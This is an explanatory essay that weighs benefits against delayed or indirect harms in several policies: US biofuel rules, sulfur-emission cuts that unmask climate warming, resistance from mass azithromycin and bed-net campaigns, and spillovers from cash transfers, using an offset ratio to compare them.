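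Under the US road fuel mandate, ethanol from newer plants must have emissions at least 20% below gasoline's, but plants whose construction began by 19 December 2007 are exempt. The EPA's *Detailed Fact Sheet* (2026) shows the mandate still growing, with totals of 26.81 billion credits for 2026 and 27.02 billion for 2027, where one credit represents roughly a gallon of ethanol. About 15 billion gallons a year are nominally for conventional fuel, nearly all of it corn ethanol, though the EPA expects actual use to fall short as Americans burn less gasoline. Most of the growth is in diesel substitutes made from soybean oil, so whether further expansion helps or harms depends more on soy than on corn.

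US tax law has gone in the opposite direction from the EU. The clean fuel production credit pays producers more for fuel with lower estimated emissions, but a 2025 law requires those estimates to leave out indirect land-use change for fuel produced from 2026 onward (IRS notice, 2026). The law also extended the credit through 2029, removed the higher rate for aviation fuel, and limited eligible crops and waste oils to those from the United States, Canada and Mexico. The IRS proposed detailed regulations in February 2026 and was still finalising them in September.

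For this credit, Congress has in effect set the loss from indirect clearing to zero, below all three original estimates in the table. RFD-TV's *Firm to Farm* says the change makes it much easier for corn ethanol and soy biodiesel to qualify. None of this is good evidence for the parity argument's second premise, that people accept sign uncertainty in other causes. The EPA cites farm incomes and energy independence to justify the larger mandate, and a government with those aims can support ethanol whatever its effect on the climate.

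## Cleaner air and faster warming after sulfur cuts

Coal and heavy oil contain sulfur, which turns into sulfur dioxide when they burn. In the air, this gas forms tiny sulfate particles that harm people's hearts and lungs. The same particles cool the planet, so governments that cut sulfur pollution also make the climate warmer. Scientists predicted this side effect long ago, and their disagreement is mostly about its size.

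### How sulfur hides warming

Sulfate particles reflect some sunlight back to space. They also brighten clouds, because water condenses on them and forms more droplets. Hausfather (2025) estimates in *How human-caused aerosols are ‘masking’ global warming* that all human-made particles cool the world by about 0.13°C directly and 0.42°C through clouds, though the cloud figure could be anywhere from 0.11 to 1°C. Without this cooling, the world would be almost 2°C warmer than before industrialisation, instead of about 1.4°C.

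Rain soon washes the particles out. Sulfate stays in the air for an average of 2.8 days in the model used in *Cleaner fuels for ships provide public health benefits with climate tradeoffs* (Sofiev, Winebrake and colleagues, 2018). Much of the carbon dioxide from the same fuel stays for centuries. If a coal power station closes, its sulfur stops having a cooling effect within weeks, but the carbon dioxide it has already emitted keeps warming the planet. Masking that warming with sulfur would mean polluting for centuries, in growing amounts as carbon dioxide built up.

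When sulfur emissions fall, the warming that follows comes from greenhouse gases already in the air. Climate scientists call this unmasking. The warming still counts as a loss, because the world is warmer than it would have been without the cut. Most of the warming appears within about two years, and the rest takes decades because the oceans warm slowly.

### The 2020 shipping rule

Until 2020, ships on the open sea could burn fuel containing up to 3.5% sulfur. On 1 January that year, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, lowered the limit to 0.5%. Some coastal areas already had a limit of 0.1%. The IMO expected ships' sulfur oxide emissions to fall by 77%, or about 8.5 million tonnes a year. A year after the new limit took effect, it estimated that they had fallen by about 70%.

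Exhaust from ships can create long bright lines in low clouds, called ship tracks. Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Global Reduction in Ship-tracks from Sulfur Regulations for Shipping Fuel*, found fewer tracks worldwide in satellite images after the rule. *Lightning declines over shipping lanes following regulation of fuel sulfur emissions* (2024) reports that low clouds over an Indian Ocean shipping lane also had fewer droplets. Lightning had been more common over shipping lanes there and in the South China Sea, and this difference shrank too. Natural changes in the weather would be unlikely to follow shipping lanes, so this is good evidence that the rule changed clouds.

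The global effect of fewer ship tracks is much harder to estimate. Scientists measure it as radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space, in watts per square metre. Yuan and colleagues could only estimate that the rule added between 0.02 and 0.22. In Hausfather's survey of eight later studies, most estimates were between 0.11 and 0.14, one was about 0.08 and one was 0.5.

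The highest figure comes from *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by James Hansen, a former NASA climate scientist. Global temperature had jumped by more than 0.4°C in two years. The paper attributes about half of the jump to El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, and most of the other half to the shipping rule.

Other groups find much less warming. Gettelman and colleagues (2024), in *Has Reducing Ship Emissions Brought Forward Global Warming?*, used climate simulations, as did Jordan and Henry (2024) and Quaglia and Visioni (2024). Farago, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of the influence of anthropogenic and natural factors*, fitted a simpler model to 170 years of climate records. They also compared the other estimates, including 0.16°C from Yuan and colleagues (2024), who treated a change over the oceans as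 if it covered the whole globe. Correcting this lowers the estimate to 0.06–0.10°C.

The table's last column shows how long the planet would take to warm by the same amount at 0.19°C per decade, the rate from 1975 to 2014 that Farago and colleagues attribute to human activity.

| Study | Warming from the rule | Equivalent years of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Farago and colleagues | 0.03 to 0.04°C by the end of 2024 | 1.5 to 2 |
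| Gettelman and colleagues | 0.04°C by 2023, 0.08°C by 2030 | 2, then 4 |
| Jordan and Henry | 0.05°C in the 2020s | 2.5 |
| Quaglia and Visioni | 0.08°C | 4 |
| Yuan and colleagues (2024), corrected | 0.06 to 0.10°C | 3 to 5 |
| Hansen and colleagues | 0.2°C | 10 |

Temperature records alone can't settle which figure is right. *Surface temperature effects of recent reductions in shipping SO2 emissions* (Watson-Parris, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect is within the range of natural variability. Quaglia and Visioni found that the rule made 2023's record heat significantly more likely, as Axios reported in *Scientists study shipping and cloud shifts for 2023's record heat* (2024). These findings are compatible, because a few hundredths of a degree of warming can make a record more likely even if nobody can detect it in the temperature data.

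### The disagreement over clouds

Hansen and the others disagree mainly about how much the loss of particles dimmed the clouds. Small differences in assumptions can change this estimate a lot. Sofiev and colleagues forecast that the rule's effect on clouds would be about 0.07 watts per square metre if sulfate mixes evenly through a cloud, but only 0.017 if it stays near the bottom. Particles also have a larger effect in clean air, so a tonne of sulfur from a ship in mid-ocean may matter more than a tonne from a power station in a polluted region.

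Hansen and colleagues worked backwards from satellite measurements showing that the Earth has been absorbing more sunlight. This avoids relying on a model of clouds, but they still had to decide how much of the extra sunlight was due to ships emitting less sulfur. *What are the causes of recent record-high global temperatures?* (Hausfather, 2025) describes a decline in low cloud over the past decade that is much larger than models predict from the sulfur cuts. The models may underestimate the effect of particles, as Hansen thinks, but warming itself may also be reducing the clouds, and natural variation could have played some part.

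Global temperature rose by about 0.3°C between 2022 and 2023, and Farago and colleagues can explain most of that rise without a large effect from cleaner ship fuel. They attribute 0.09°C to El Niño, 0.075°C to an unusual pattern of warm water in the Indian Ocean, 0.07°C to a warm North Atlantic and 0.025°C to a slightly brighter sun. However, they don't know whether the North Atlantic warmed naturally. If cleaner ship fuel caused some of that warmth, their method wrongly attributes the fuel's contribution to the North Atlantic.

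Their narrow error ranges (0.025 to 0.031°C in one case) are also less informative than they look, because Farago and colleagues assumed the rule's radiative forcing was either 0.1 or 0.15, based on earlier studies, and calculated the warming that would follow. At the same ratio of warming to forcing, Hansen's forcing of 0.5 would give about 0.14°C. His estimate of 0.2°C is presumably higher because he thinks the climate is more sensitive than most scientists do. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Hansen and Kharecha (2025) say they are more than 99% confident that doubling carbon dioxide would cause substantially more than 3°C of warming.

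Seven of the eight studies that Hausfather reviewed estimate that the rule caused 0.03 to 0.08°C of warming. Several of them use similar climate models and could share the same mistake about clouds, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent measurements would be. The best guess is still in that range, but we can't rule out 0.2°C.

### East Asia's cleaner air

China's clean-up cut sulfur emissions more than the shipping rule did. Annual East Asian sulfur dioxide emissions have fallen by about 20 million tonnes, or roughly 75%, since around 2010. Samset, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration*. They ran each of eight climate models ten times with weak air pollution policies everywhere and ten times with strong policies in East Asia only, then compared the results.

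The clean-up warmed the world by 0.07°C on average across models, with a standard deviation of 0.05°C. One model showed 0.15°C of warming and another showed slight cooling, mainly because they represent clouds over the North Pacific differently. Hausfather's separate estimate for China, made with a simpler model, is 0.06°C.

This is enough to explain much of the recent acceleration in warming. With natural variation filtered out, the rate rose from 0.18°C per decade before 2010 to about 0.25°C per decade afterwards. Samset and colleagues attribute up to 0.05°C per decade of the new rate to cleaner air in East Asia. They call this an upper limit because it assumes that all the warming from the cuts has already appeared. Hausfather estimates that sulfur cuts worldwide, including those from ships, caused about 0.14°C of the 0.5°C of warming since 2007.

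A newer analysis suggests there is more acceleration to explain. Space Daily's *The danger now is not only that the planet is warming* (2026) describes a March 2026 paper in which Foster and Rahmstorf estimate that the planet has warmed by about 0.35°C per decade since 2015. Hausfather's 0.14°C, spread over 18 years, comes to only 0.08°C per decade. If Foster and Rahmstorf are right, either sulfur cuts have a larger effect than most models predict or something else is also speeding up warming.

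East Asia's sulfur cuts should contribute less to warming in future, because the region has less than 10 million tonnes a year left to cut. India's emissions are still rising, so cleaning its air later would reveal more warming.

### Deaths avoided

Before the shipping rule took effect, Sofiev and colleagues estimated how many deaths it would prevent. They combined ship movements with a model of how pollution spreads, then applied published estimates of how fine particles affect death rates. They projected that the rule would cut deaths from lung cancer and heart disease caused by ship pollution from about 403,000 to about 266,000 a year. This would prevent 137,000 deaths a year (95% confidence interval 74,000 to 200,000), about 80% of them in Asia. The rule would also prevent 7.6 million cases of childhood asthma.

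The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty because it assumes a fixed shape for the relationship between pollution and deaths. Sofiev and colleagues assumed that risk rises in a straight line with pollution. With a curve that flattens out, which many other studies use, their estimate of lung cancer deaths from ships would be less than a third as high. For East Asia, their estimate of all deaths from ship pollution is ten times that of an earlier study.

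Other global estimates vary too. Dry Cargo, a trade magazine, cites a study that Finland submitted to the IMO in 2016, which found that keeping the old limit would cause more than 570,000 extra deaths between 2020 and 2025, or roughly 100,000 a year. *Progress and Pollution* (2012) gives a much lower estimate of up to 60,000 deaths a year from all ship emissions, by James Corbett, who later worked on the Sofiev study. If the rule prevented 34% of those deaths, as in that study, it would save about 20,000 people a year.

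For China, Hausfather cites estimates that cleaner air prevents hundreds of thousands of deaths a year.

### Whether the shipping rule backfired

The rule's gain is in lives and its loss is in degrees, so the offset ratio needs a conversion between them. One option is to count the deaths that the extra warming causes:

r = warming × yearly deaths per degree ÷ yearly deaths avoided

The number of deaths per degree of warming is poorly known because it depends on harvests, heatwaves, disease and how well people adapt. But we can solve the formula for the number at which r would reach 1.

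| Warming from the rule | Deaths avoided per year | Yearly deaths per degree at which r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04°C | 137,000 | 3.4 million |
| 0.2°C | 137,000 | 690,000 |
| 0.04°C | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.2°C | 20,000 | 100,000 |

In the first row, each degree of warming would have to kill more people a year than all outdoor air pollution did in 2012, when the World Health Organization put the toll at about 3 million. That is very unlikely, so r is probably well below 1. In the last row, warming would need to kill only 100,000 people a year per degree, which is quite believable. Someone who accepts both Hansen's estimate and the old, low estimate of deaths could reasonably conclude that the rule does more harm than good. For East Asia, 200,000 avoided deaths a year and 0.07°C of warming give a break-even point of 2.9 million deaths a year per degree.

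Deaths are an imperfect common unit because someone who loses a few months of life counts the same as someone who loses fifty years. Years of life lost would be a better measure. *Health Impact of Air Pollution from Shipping in the Baltic Sea* uses it for Sweden, where low-sulfur fuel cut the yearly loss from 4,161 years of life to 2,680. But neither measure includes coral reefs or flooded homes, or reflects that most of the people who breathe cleaner air live near Asian shipping lanes while the warming affects everyone.

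The time horizon also matters, because people breathe cleaner air as soon as ships change fuel, while some of the harm from warming, such as sea level rise, takes decades. A calculation that stops in 2030 will therefore make the rule look better than one that runs to 2100. But ships would stop emitting sulfur anyway if they gave up oil, so the rule partly brought forward warming that would have happened later.

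The IMO adopted the rule to improve air quality and protect health and the environment, not to cool the planet. People who say it backfired usually judge it by temperature alone, and by that measure it did harm. The warming wasn't a surprise, since Sofiev and colleagues described the trade-off between health and climate almost two years before the rule began. On the best current estimates, the rule's health benefits outweigh its climate harm, so it is weak support for the parity argument's first premise.

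Bringing back high-sulfur fuel would do a lot of harm for only 0.04°C of cooling. Governments could instead slow warming by cutting methane, a strong greenhouse gas that stays in the air for only about a decade. Deliberately adding cleaner reflecting particles to the air would be solar geoengineering, which is controversial.

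## Drug and insecticide resistance from mass health campaigns

Like the shipping rule, mass health campaigns can save lives quickly while some of their harm comes later. Giving an antibiotic to every young child in a district, or an insecticide-treated net to every household, favours the bacteria or mosquitoes that can survive exposure. If these spread, the drug or insecticide will protect fewer people.

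Suppose 3% of the bacteria of one species in a village carry a gene that protects them from an antibiotic. The drug kills most of the rest and the survivors multiply, so a month later perhaps 30% carry the gene. Children pass the resistant bacteria to their families and neighbours. Some bacteria can also copy the gene to other species, so harmless gut bacteria may pass resistance to ones that cause disease. If people stop taking the drug, susceptible bacteria often spread again, though resistance may not fall to its original level. Mosquitoes become resistant to insecticides in much the same way, except that they get resistance genes only from their parents.

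A trial of the campaign will miss most of this harm. It typically compares deaths among young children in treated and untreated villages for two or three years. An adult who dies of resistant pneumonia ten years later in a distant city is in neither group. If resistant bacteria reach the untreated villages during the trial, they may cause deaths in both groups, and those deaths will not show up as a difference between them.

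### Azithromycin for young children

Azithromycin is a common antibiotic, and by 2018 health programmes had given out more than 600 million doses against trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. In 2009 a trial in Ethiopia suggested that the drug also prevented child deaths. Keenan, Bailey and colleagues tested this in a much larger trial called MORDOR, reported in *Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa* (2018). They randomly assigned 1,533 communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania to azithromycin or a placebo, and offered every child aged 1 to 59 months a dose every six months for two years.

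| Country | Deaths per 1,000 child-years on placebo | Reduction with azithromycin | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | 27.5 | 18.1% | 10.0 to 25.5% |
| Malawi | 9.6 | 5.7% | −9.7 to 18.9% |
| Tanzania | 5.5 | 3.4% | −21.2 to 23.0% |
| All three | 16.5 | 13.5% | 6.7 to 19.8% |

The drug clearly reduced child deaths in Niger. The results from the other two countries are too imprecise to show whether it worked less well there, and the differences between countries were not significant. But even an 18% reduction in deaths would save only about 1 child per 1,000 each year in Tanzania, compared with 5 in Niger, because child mortality was much lower in Tanzania.

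Keenan and colleagues warned that resistance could reduce or reverse the benefit. They saw no sign of this during the trial. The reduction in deaths grew from 7% in the first six months to 22% in the last six, although this trend could be due to chance.

However, resistance increased. In *Macrolide Resistance in MORDOR I*, Doan, Arzika and colleagues (2019) sampled children in 30 other communities in Niger, randomly assigned to the same treatments. Macrolides are the class of antibiotics that includes azithromycin. Six months after the fourth dose, 12.3% of pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, was resistant to macrolides in treated communities, compared with 2.9% in untreated ones. The prevalence of macrolide resistance genes in the gut was 68% in treated communities and 46% in untreated ones. Resistance to other kinds of antibiotic did not clearly increase.

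That changed as treatment continued. After four years in the same 30 communities, macrolide resistance genes in the gut were 7.5 times as common with azithromycin as with placebo, according to *Selection of Macrolide and Non-Macrolide Resistance with Mass Azithromycin Distribution*. Genes for resistance to other drugs, including beta-lactams such as penicillin, had also become more common. This is more worrying than macrolide resistance alone, because doctors use beta-lactams to treat many serious infections.

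Some resistance fades when treatment stops. *Impact of azithromycin mass drug administration on the antibiotic-resistant gut microbiome* cites a Tanzanian study in which the resistant share of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, rose from 16% to 61% within a month of a mass distribution and fell to 31% by six months. But a campaign to prevent child deaths has no planned end, unlike one to eliminate trachoma. Tom Lietman, who worked on MORDOR, suggests resistance could still level off because children stop getting the drug at age five (CIDRAP's *Trial supports mass azithromycin distribution to all kids under 5*).

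### Treating only infants

The World Health Organization's (WHO) 2020 guideline recommended against universal use of mass azithromycin. It said countries in sub-Saharan Africa could consider the drug for infants aged 1 to 11 months where more than 60 of every 1,000 babies die before their first birthday, or more than 80 die before their fifth. It said those countries should also monitor deaths, side effects and resistance, and strengthen other child health programmes. WHO set the age limit to treat fewer people and focus on the group that seemed to benefit most.

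*Azithromycin to Reduce Mortality* (O'Brien, Arzika and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of AVENIR, a later trial in 3,000 communities in Niger and the first to test treating infants alone. In some communities all children aged 1 to 59 months got azithromycin, in some only infants did, and in some nobody did. Treating the whole age group reduced deaths by 14%, but treating infants alone had no significant effect. Infant mortality was 17% lower when older children got the drug too, perhaps because infants caught fewer infections from them.

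Two other large trials that treated only infants also found no benefit. Haidara, Adubra and colleagues (2025), in *Mass Azithromycin Provision for Infants in Mali and Survival*, followed about 149,000 infants in the LAKANA trial. There were 11.9 deaths per 1,000 child-years with placebo, 11.8 with azithromycin twice a year and 11.3 with four doses a year. In Burkina Faso, *Integration of azithromycin mass administration to 1–11-month-old children* (2026) reports 2.6 deaths per 1,000 child-years with the drug and 2.5 without it.

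The evidence for treating all children under five is better, though mixed outside Niger. One trial in Burkina Faso recorded 8.2 deaths per 1,000 child-years with azithromycin and 10.0 with placebo (*The role of seasonal malaria chemoprevention in the effect of azithromycin*), but the difference was not quite significant. Another, in Burkina Faso and Mali, added azithromycin to children's rainy-season malaria drugs and found no benefit. *Mass drug administration trials of azithromycin* (Kong and So, 2025) points out that this second trial was designed to detect a 25% reduction, so it could easily have missed a 14% reduction. Children in AVENIR benefited from azithromycin even though seasonal malaria drugs were routine there.

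*Mass azithromycin distribution and antibiotic resistance in the gut and nasopharynx* (Doan, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) compared 150 of the AVENIR communities after two years. Macrolide resistance genes in the gut were 16% more abundant where all young children got the drug than where nobody did. Where only infants got it, they were 4% more abundant, which could be due to chance. Resistance to other classes of antibiotic did not clearly increase.

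The 16% increase is much smaller than the earlier Niger studies found, but this doesn't mean that azithromycin now causes less resistance. Doan and colleagues suggest that resistance was already higher in untreated villages because people were using more antibiotics generally. Resistant bacteria may also have spread from treated villages to untreated ones, which would make the comparison understate the effect. The study's genetic tests also don't show how many infections became harder to treat.

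In the LAKANA trial, giving infants azithromycin twice a year didn't measurably increase resistance. Juma and colleagues' *Analysis of antimicrobial resistance in the LAKANA trial of azithromycin administration* (2026) reports macrolide resistance in 14.5% of pneumococcus samples from young children after three years, compared with 13.4% with placebo. The researchers couldn't rule out a modest increase with four doses a year.

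WHO's age limit therefore seems to have removed most of the benefit along with most of the resistance. If treating infants saves almost no lives, r could exceed 1 even with very little resistance. The net effect is probably small, and its sign is unclear.

### Bed nets and resistant mosquitoes

Nearly all insecticide-treated nets contain pyrethroids, which repel mosquitoes or kill them on contact. A net protects the person under it by blocking bites and protects neighbours by killing mosquitoes that would have bitten them. Resistant mosquitoes survive contact and breed. Some have a mutation that makes their nerves less sensitive to pyrethroids, while others produce more of the enzymes that break the insecticide down.

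An intact net still blocks bites from resistant mosquitoes, but neighbours lose much of their protection and holes in the net matter more. Researchers measure the loss in experimental huts, where volunteers sleep under nets, by counting the dead mosquitoes in the morning. *Chlorfenapyr-pyrethroid nets for pyrethroid-resistant malaria vectors* lists one set of Cameroonian tests in which pyrethroid-only nets killed about 18% of mosquitoes, while nets that also contained chlorfenapyr killed up to 88%.

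Chlorfenapyr disrupts energy production in the mosquito's cells instead of attacking its nerves, so resistance to pyrethroids doesn't normally protect against it. Randomised trials across groups of villages in Tanzania and Benin found that chlorfenapyr nets reduced malaria infections compared with older types, according to *Chlorfenapyr bednets effectively overcome pyrethroid resistance escalation* (2026). In the same paper's tests in Uganda, the nets killed highly resistant mosquitoes but prevented fewer bites than pyrethroid-only nets did. Chlorfenapyr doesn't repel mosquitoes, so much of the benefit goes to users' neighbours.

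Nets with two active ingredients didn't reliably reverse pyrethroid resistance. *Impact of dual active ingredients long-lasting insecticidal nets on the genetic structure* (2025) tracked a resistance mutation in 60 groups of villages in southern Benin that received different nets. In one mosquito species, the mutation became less common with chlorfenapyr nets. In another, it became less common in the first year but rose above its original level in the second.

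Resistance to chlorfenapyr itself has started to appear. The Ugandan paper notes resistant mosquitoes in Cameroon, and *Are Environmental volatiles contributing to Insecticide resistance in Anopheles Mosquitoes in Ghana?* (2025) reports that a standard dose killed only 80 to 84% of mosquitoes at one petroleum site, 95 to 97% at a mining site, and all of them at several other sites. As the title suggests, pollution may be partly responsible, so nets may not have caused all of this resistance. At a test site in southern Benin, mosquitoes were still susceptible to chlorfenapyr (*Durability of the insecticidal activity of next-generation insecticide treated nets*, 2026).

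A modelling study of Tanzania, *Comparative malaria impact of chlorfenapyr-α-cypermethrin nets versus pyrethroid-only and pyrethroid-piperonyl butoxide nets* (2026), concludes that combining two insecticides slows resistance. This makes sense when both work, because a mosquito that survives one will usually die from the other. Where most mosquitoes already resist pyrethroids, chlorfenapyr does most of the killing, so I expect the combination to delay resistance to chlorfenapyr much less.

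### Whether resistance could outweigh the lives saved

A campaign can't do net harm just by making its own drug or insecticide ineffective. If pyrethroid nets stopped killing mosquitoes, most people would be about as exposed to malaria as if nobody had handed out nets, and they would still have had years of protection. For r to exceed 1, the resistance has to harm people in some other way. It could make insecticide sprays useless too, or leave people more vulnerable because they had built up less immunity to malaria while the nets worked. With azithromycin, the main danger is to sick people who need antibiotics that no longer work.

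The size of that danger depends on how many lives the campaign saves, how many people die because treatments work less well, how much of the resistance the campaign caused, and how soon a replacement becomes available. In symbols,

r = (c × D × Y) ÷ (G × N)

The campaign averts G deaths a year for N years. Resistance causes D deaths a year for Y years, until a new drug arrives or the resistance fades, and the campaign is responsible for a share c of those deaths.

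In an illustrative case, a country treats a million young children for ten years. Azithromycin averted 5.0 deaths per 1,000 child-years in MORDOR's Niger communities (*Optimizing the Number of Child Deaths Averted with Mass Azithromycin Distribution*). At that rate, the country would avert 5,000 deaths a year. Averting 1,000 a year is more realistic where fewer children die, since that figure lies between the estimates for Malawi and Burkina Faso. The values of c and Y are invented.

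| Deaths averted per year (G) | Campaign's share of resistance (c) | Years of loss (Y) | Yearly deaths from resistance at which r = 1 (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | 5 | 20,000 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 20 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 20 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 40 | 250 |

In the second row, resistance would have to kill 5,000 people a year for 20 years. That is possible, because the victims could include adults and people in neighbouring countries, but it is a lot for one class of antibiotic. In the last row, 250 deaths a year would be enough. A country with a million young children has several million people, so that figure is quite believable, especially if resistance spreads to beta-lactams.

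The benefit also shrinks as countries get healthier. Haidara and colleagues originally expected about 70 infant deaths per 1,000 births in Mali, but the rate in their placebo group was equivalent to about 36. A programme's r could therefore rise from low to high over decades, even if resistance gets no worse.

Defenders of mass treatment reply that withholding a working drug also leads to deaths. Under the conditions of the Niger trial, waiting a year would mean about 5,000 more deaths for every million children. Waiting also may not keep the drug effective, since farmers give antibiotics to livestock and street vendors sell them without prescriptions. WHO adds in its guideline that many people in poor areas can't get antibiotics when they need them, and that it would be unethical for them to forgo a potentially life-saving drug.

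The guideline also defends treatment in high-mortality areas by arguing that the risk of resistance is unknown and later deaths are hypothetical. This argument is weaker because an unknown loss still counts towards the expected value. The trials provide a better reason for treating all young children in places like Niger, where the benefit is large and r is probably below 1. Where few children die, an average r above or below 1 is defensible. For nets, r is very likely below 1, since resistance mostly reduces their future benefit and newer nets restore some of it.

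The azithromycin case thus provides some support for the parity argument's first premise, but only in certain places. It also counts against the second premise, because WHO advised against a life-saving programme in most countries partly over a harm that nobody had measured. Niger, Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Mali now give the drug to all children aged 1 to 59 months, a wider group than the 2020 guideline allows, and are monitoring resistance. A follow-up to AVENIR is testing bacteria from sick children and checking how far resistance spreads between villages. In April 2026, WHO (2026) announced that it was updating the guideline and would convene its expert group in Geneva that summer.

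## Effects of cash transfers on people who do not receive them

A spillover is an effect on people who did not receive an intervention, such as the harm that resistant bacteria spreading from a treated village do to people who never took the drug. Some of the best measurements of spillovers come from trials of cash transfers. The charity GiveDirectly runs one of the best-known cash transfer programmes, which sends poor African households a single payment of about $1,000 each by mobile phone to spend as they like.

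The money can affect neighbours in several ways:

- Recipients spend it at local shops and mills, whose owners and workers then earn more.
- If sellers can't supply more, prices rise, which hurts neighbours who buy and helps those who sell.
- Neighbours may feel envious, or less satisfied with their own lives.
- Recipients may share the money, or stop needing help from relatives.

### How a trial can miss spillovers

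The simplest trial allocates cash by lottery among poor households in a village and compares winners with losers. Suppose the transfers raise the winners' spending by 100. If they also raise the losers' spending by 30, the measured gain is only 70. If they lower the losers' spending by 30, the measured gain is 130, so the programme looks better because it harmed the losers.

Comparing whole villages fully captures the effects on people who do not receive cash only if those effects stay inside each village. Where villages are close together, people shop and work in neighbouring ones, so the effects can spread. Researchers can therefore randomise the share of villages that get cash in each wider area, then compare non-recipients in areas where many villages got cash with non-recipients in areas where few did. This comparison would still miss an effect that reached every area equally.

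### The Kenya experiment

Egger, Haushofer and colleagues used this design in 653 villages in western Kenya (*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, 2022). They divided the villages into 68 groups. GiveDirectly gave cash in two-thirds of the villages in each of 33 groups, and in one-third of the villages in each of the other 35. In the chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof (a rough sign of poverty) received about $1,000 over eight months. About a third of households qualified.

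More than 10,500 households each received cash equal to about 75% of a year's spending. In the 12 months with the most transfers, the cash equalled about 16% of the treated areas' annual output. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly.

About 18 months after the transfers began, recipients and non-recipients were both spending around 13% more than they would have without the programme. The non-recipients' extra income came mostly from wages. They had not borrowed or sold assets to pay for the extra spending, and recipients had shared little of the cash with them. Business revenue rose by 65% in villages that received transfers and by 48% in villages that did not.

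Egger and colleagues summarised these effects as a local multiplier, which is the area's extra output, adjusted for inflation, per dollar of cash:

multiplier = extra local output over 29 months ÷ cash transferred

They calculated it once from what people and businesses spent and again from what they earned.

| Spending | Per $1 of cash | Earnings | Per $1 of cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday consumption | 1.20 | Business profits | 1.68 |
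| Durable goods and housing | 0.84 | Wages | 0.69 |
| Business investment | 0.48 | Capital income | 0.06 |
| Business inventories | 0.07 | Business taxes | 0.04 |
| Total | 2.58 | Total | 2.47 |

A multiplier this large is possible because little of the money leaves the area quickly. Households spent about 76 cents of each extra dollar on local goods and labour. The people who earn that money then spend 76% of it locally, and so on. The rounds add up to 0.76 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 3.2.

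The estimate of 2.5 is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.4. Few surveys took place soon after the payments, when people probably spent the most. Leaving out the first nine months lowers the two estimates to 2.1 and 1.4. A cautious correction for goods brought in from elsewhere lowers the spending estimate from 2.6 to about 2.05. The evidence that neighbours gained is stronger than the evidence for any particular multiplier.

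Higher prices did not cancel these gains. Egger and colleagues tracked 70 products in 61 markets every month and found that prices rose by 0.1% on average. Even in the month when the most cash arrived near a market, prices probably rose by less than 1%. Prices probably rose so little because local businesses had idle capacity. The average non-farm business had 1.9 customers an hour and most had only one worker, so a mill owner who had been waiting for customers could grind more grain at little extra cost.

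However, the poorest neighbours gained little. In the World Bank's *Who benefits from the indirect effects of cash transfer programs?*, the economist Berk Özler points out that annual spending, adjusted for local prices, rose by $412 among households too well off to qualify but by only $21 among poor households in villages that received no transfers. The $21 increase is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

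Özler suggests that better-off households gained more because they were more likely to own businesses. But Wiebe (2024), in *Reanalysis of Egger et al. (2022)*, found larger gains among households that had no business revenue at the start. Wiebe found no coding errors in Egger et al. and trusts its main results. He also estimated that the programme reduced spending by $111 among poor non-recipients with the fewest assets, but the margin of error was larger than the estimate.

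### Fewer infant deaths

Researchers later returned to the same villages and collected records of more than 100,000 births. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) reports that in recipient households, deaths before age one fell by 48%, or about 19.5 per 1,000 births, and deaths before age five fell by 45%. Cash paid to nearby villages seems to have contributed to the fall in infant deaths.

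The fall in infant deaths among recipient households was largest when the money arrived around the time of birth, and it disappeared once the payments ended. Women in recipient households worked about half as many hours in late pregnancy and the first months after birth, and more of them gave birth in hospital. Walker and colleagues found no overall change in infant deaths among households that didn't qualify, but some evidence of a fall among the poorest of them.

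### Neighbours who felt worse off

An earlier GiveDirectly trial in Kenya had more worrying results. A 2015 paper on the trial, "Your Gain is My Pain", found that neighbours who received nothing became much less satisfied with their lives, and that their assets and consumption fell by smaller but statistically significant amounts. This is according to Özler's summary of the paper, which Opalo quotes in *More on the apparently transient effects of unconditional cash transfers*. The psychological evidence was mixed, though. Haushofer, Shapiro and Thomas reported that GiveDirectly's transfers did not harm neighbours' psychological well-being on average, and they found an increase in optimism.

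When the trial's three-year results came out in 2018, the Center for Global Development argued that they implied implausibly large harm to neighbours. That argument assumed that everyone in the village suffered equally. According to Özler, about 10% of households in a treated village were eligible but lost the lottery, and about 80% were ineligible. Of these two groups, the trial had surveyed only the first.

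The offset ratio, r, depends heavily on how many neighbours are affected. Suppose each affected neighbour loses half as much well-being as a recipient gains. If only lottery losers are affected, there is about one per recipient and r is about 0.5. If ineligible households lose as much as lottery losers, there are about nine affected neighbours per recipient and r is about 4.5. The later Kenya experiment makes the second case unlikely, since it found large income gains for ineligible households and no significant psychological harm to non-recipients.

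Choosing recipients by lottery may explain much of the psychological harm. Baseler, Gazeaud and Snowberg (2026), in *Spillover Effects of Transfer Programs*, combined evidence from experiments on cash and in-kind transfers. They found that people who lost a lottery within their village had worse psychological outcomes in the longer term, especially if they were poor, but people left out by an eligibility rule did not. Losing a random draw to an equally poor neighbour may feel less fair than not qualifying. If so, researchers caused some of the harm by the way they tested the programme, and GiveDirectly can largely avoid that harm by paying every household in a village, as it now usually does.

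### Food prices in the Philippines and Mexico

The clearest evidence of physical harm comes from Pantawid, a Philippine programme that pays poor families who meet conditions such as sending their children to school. It supported about four million households in 2019 (World Bank, *In Fighting Poverty, Cash Transfer Programs Should Be Wary of Negative Spillovers*, 2019). Filmer, Friedman, Kandpal and Onishi (2021) compared villages randomly assigned to the programme with villages that were not. In the programme villages, protein-rich foods became 5 to 7% more expensive, and prices of other goods rose less. Stunting (being very short for one's age, usually from poor nutrition) rose by about 11 percentage points among young children in ineligible families. Both effects were larger in remote villages and where the cash was large relative to village income.

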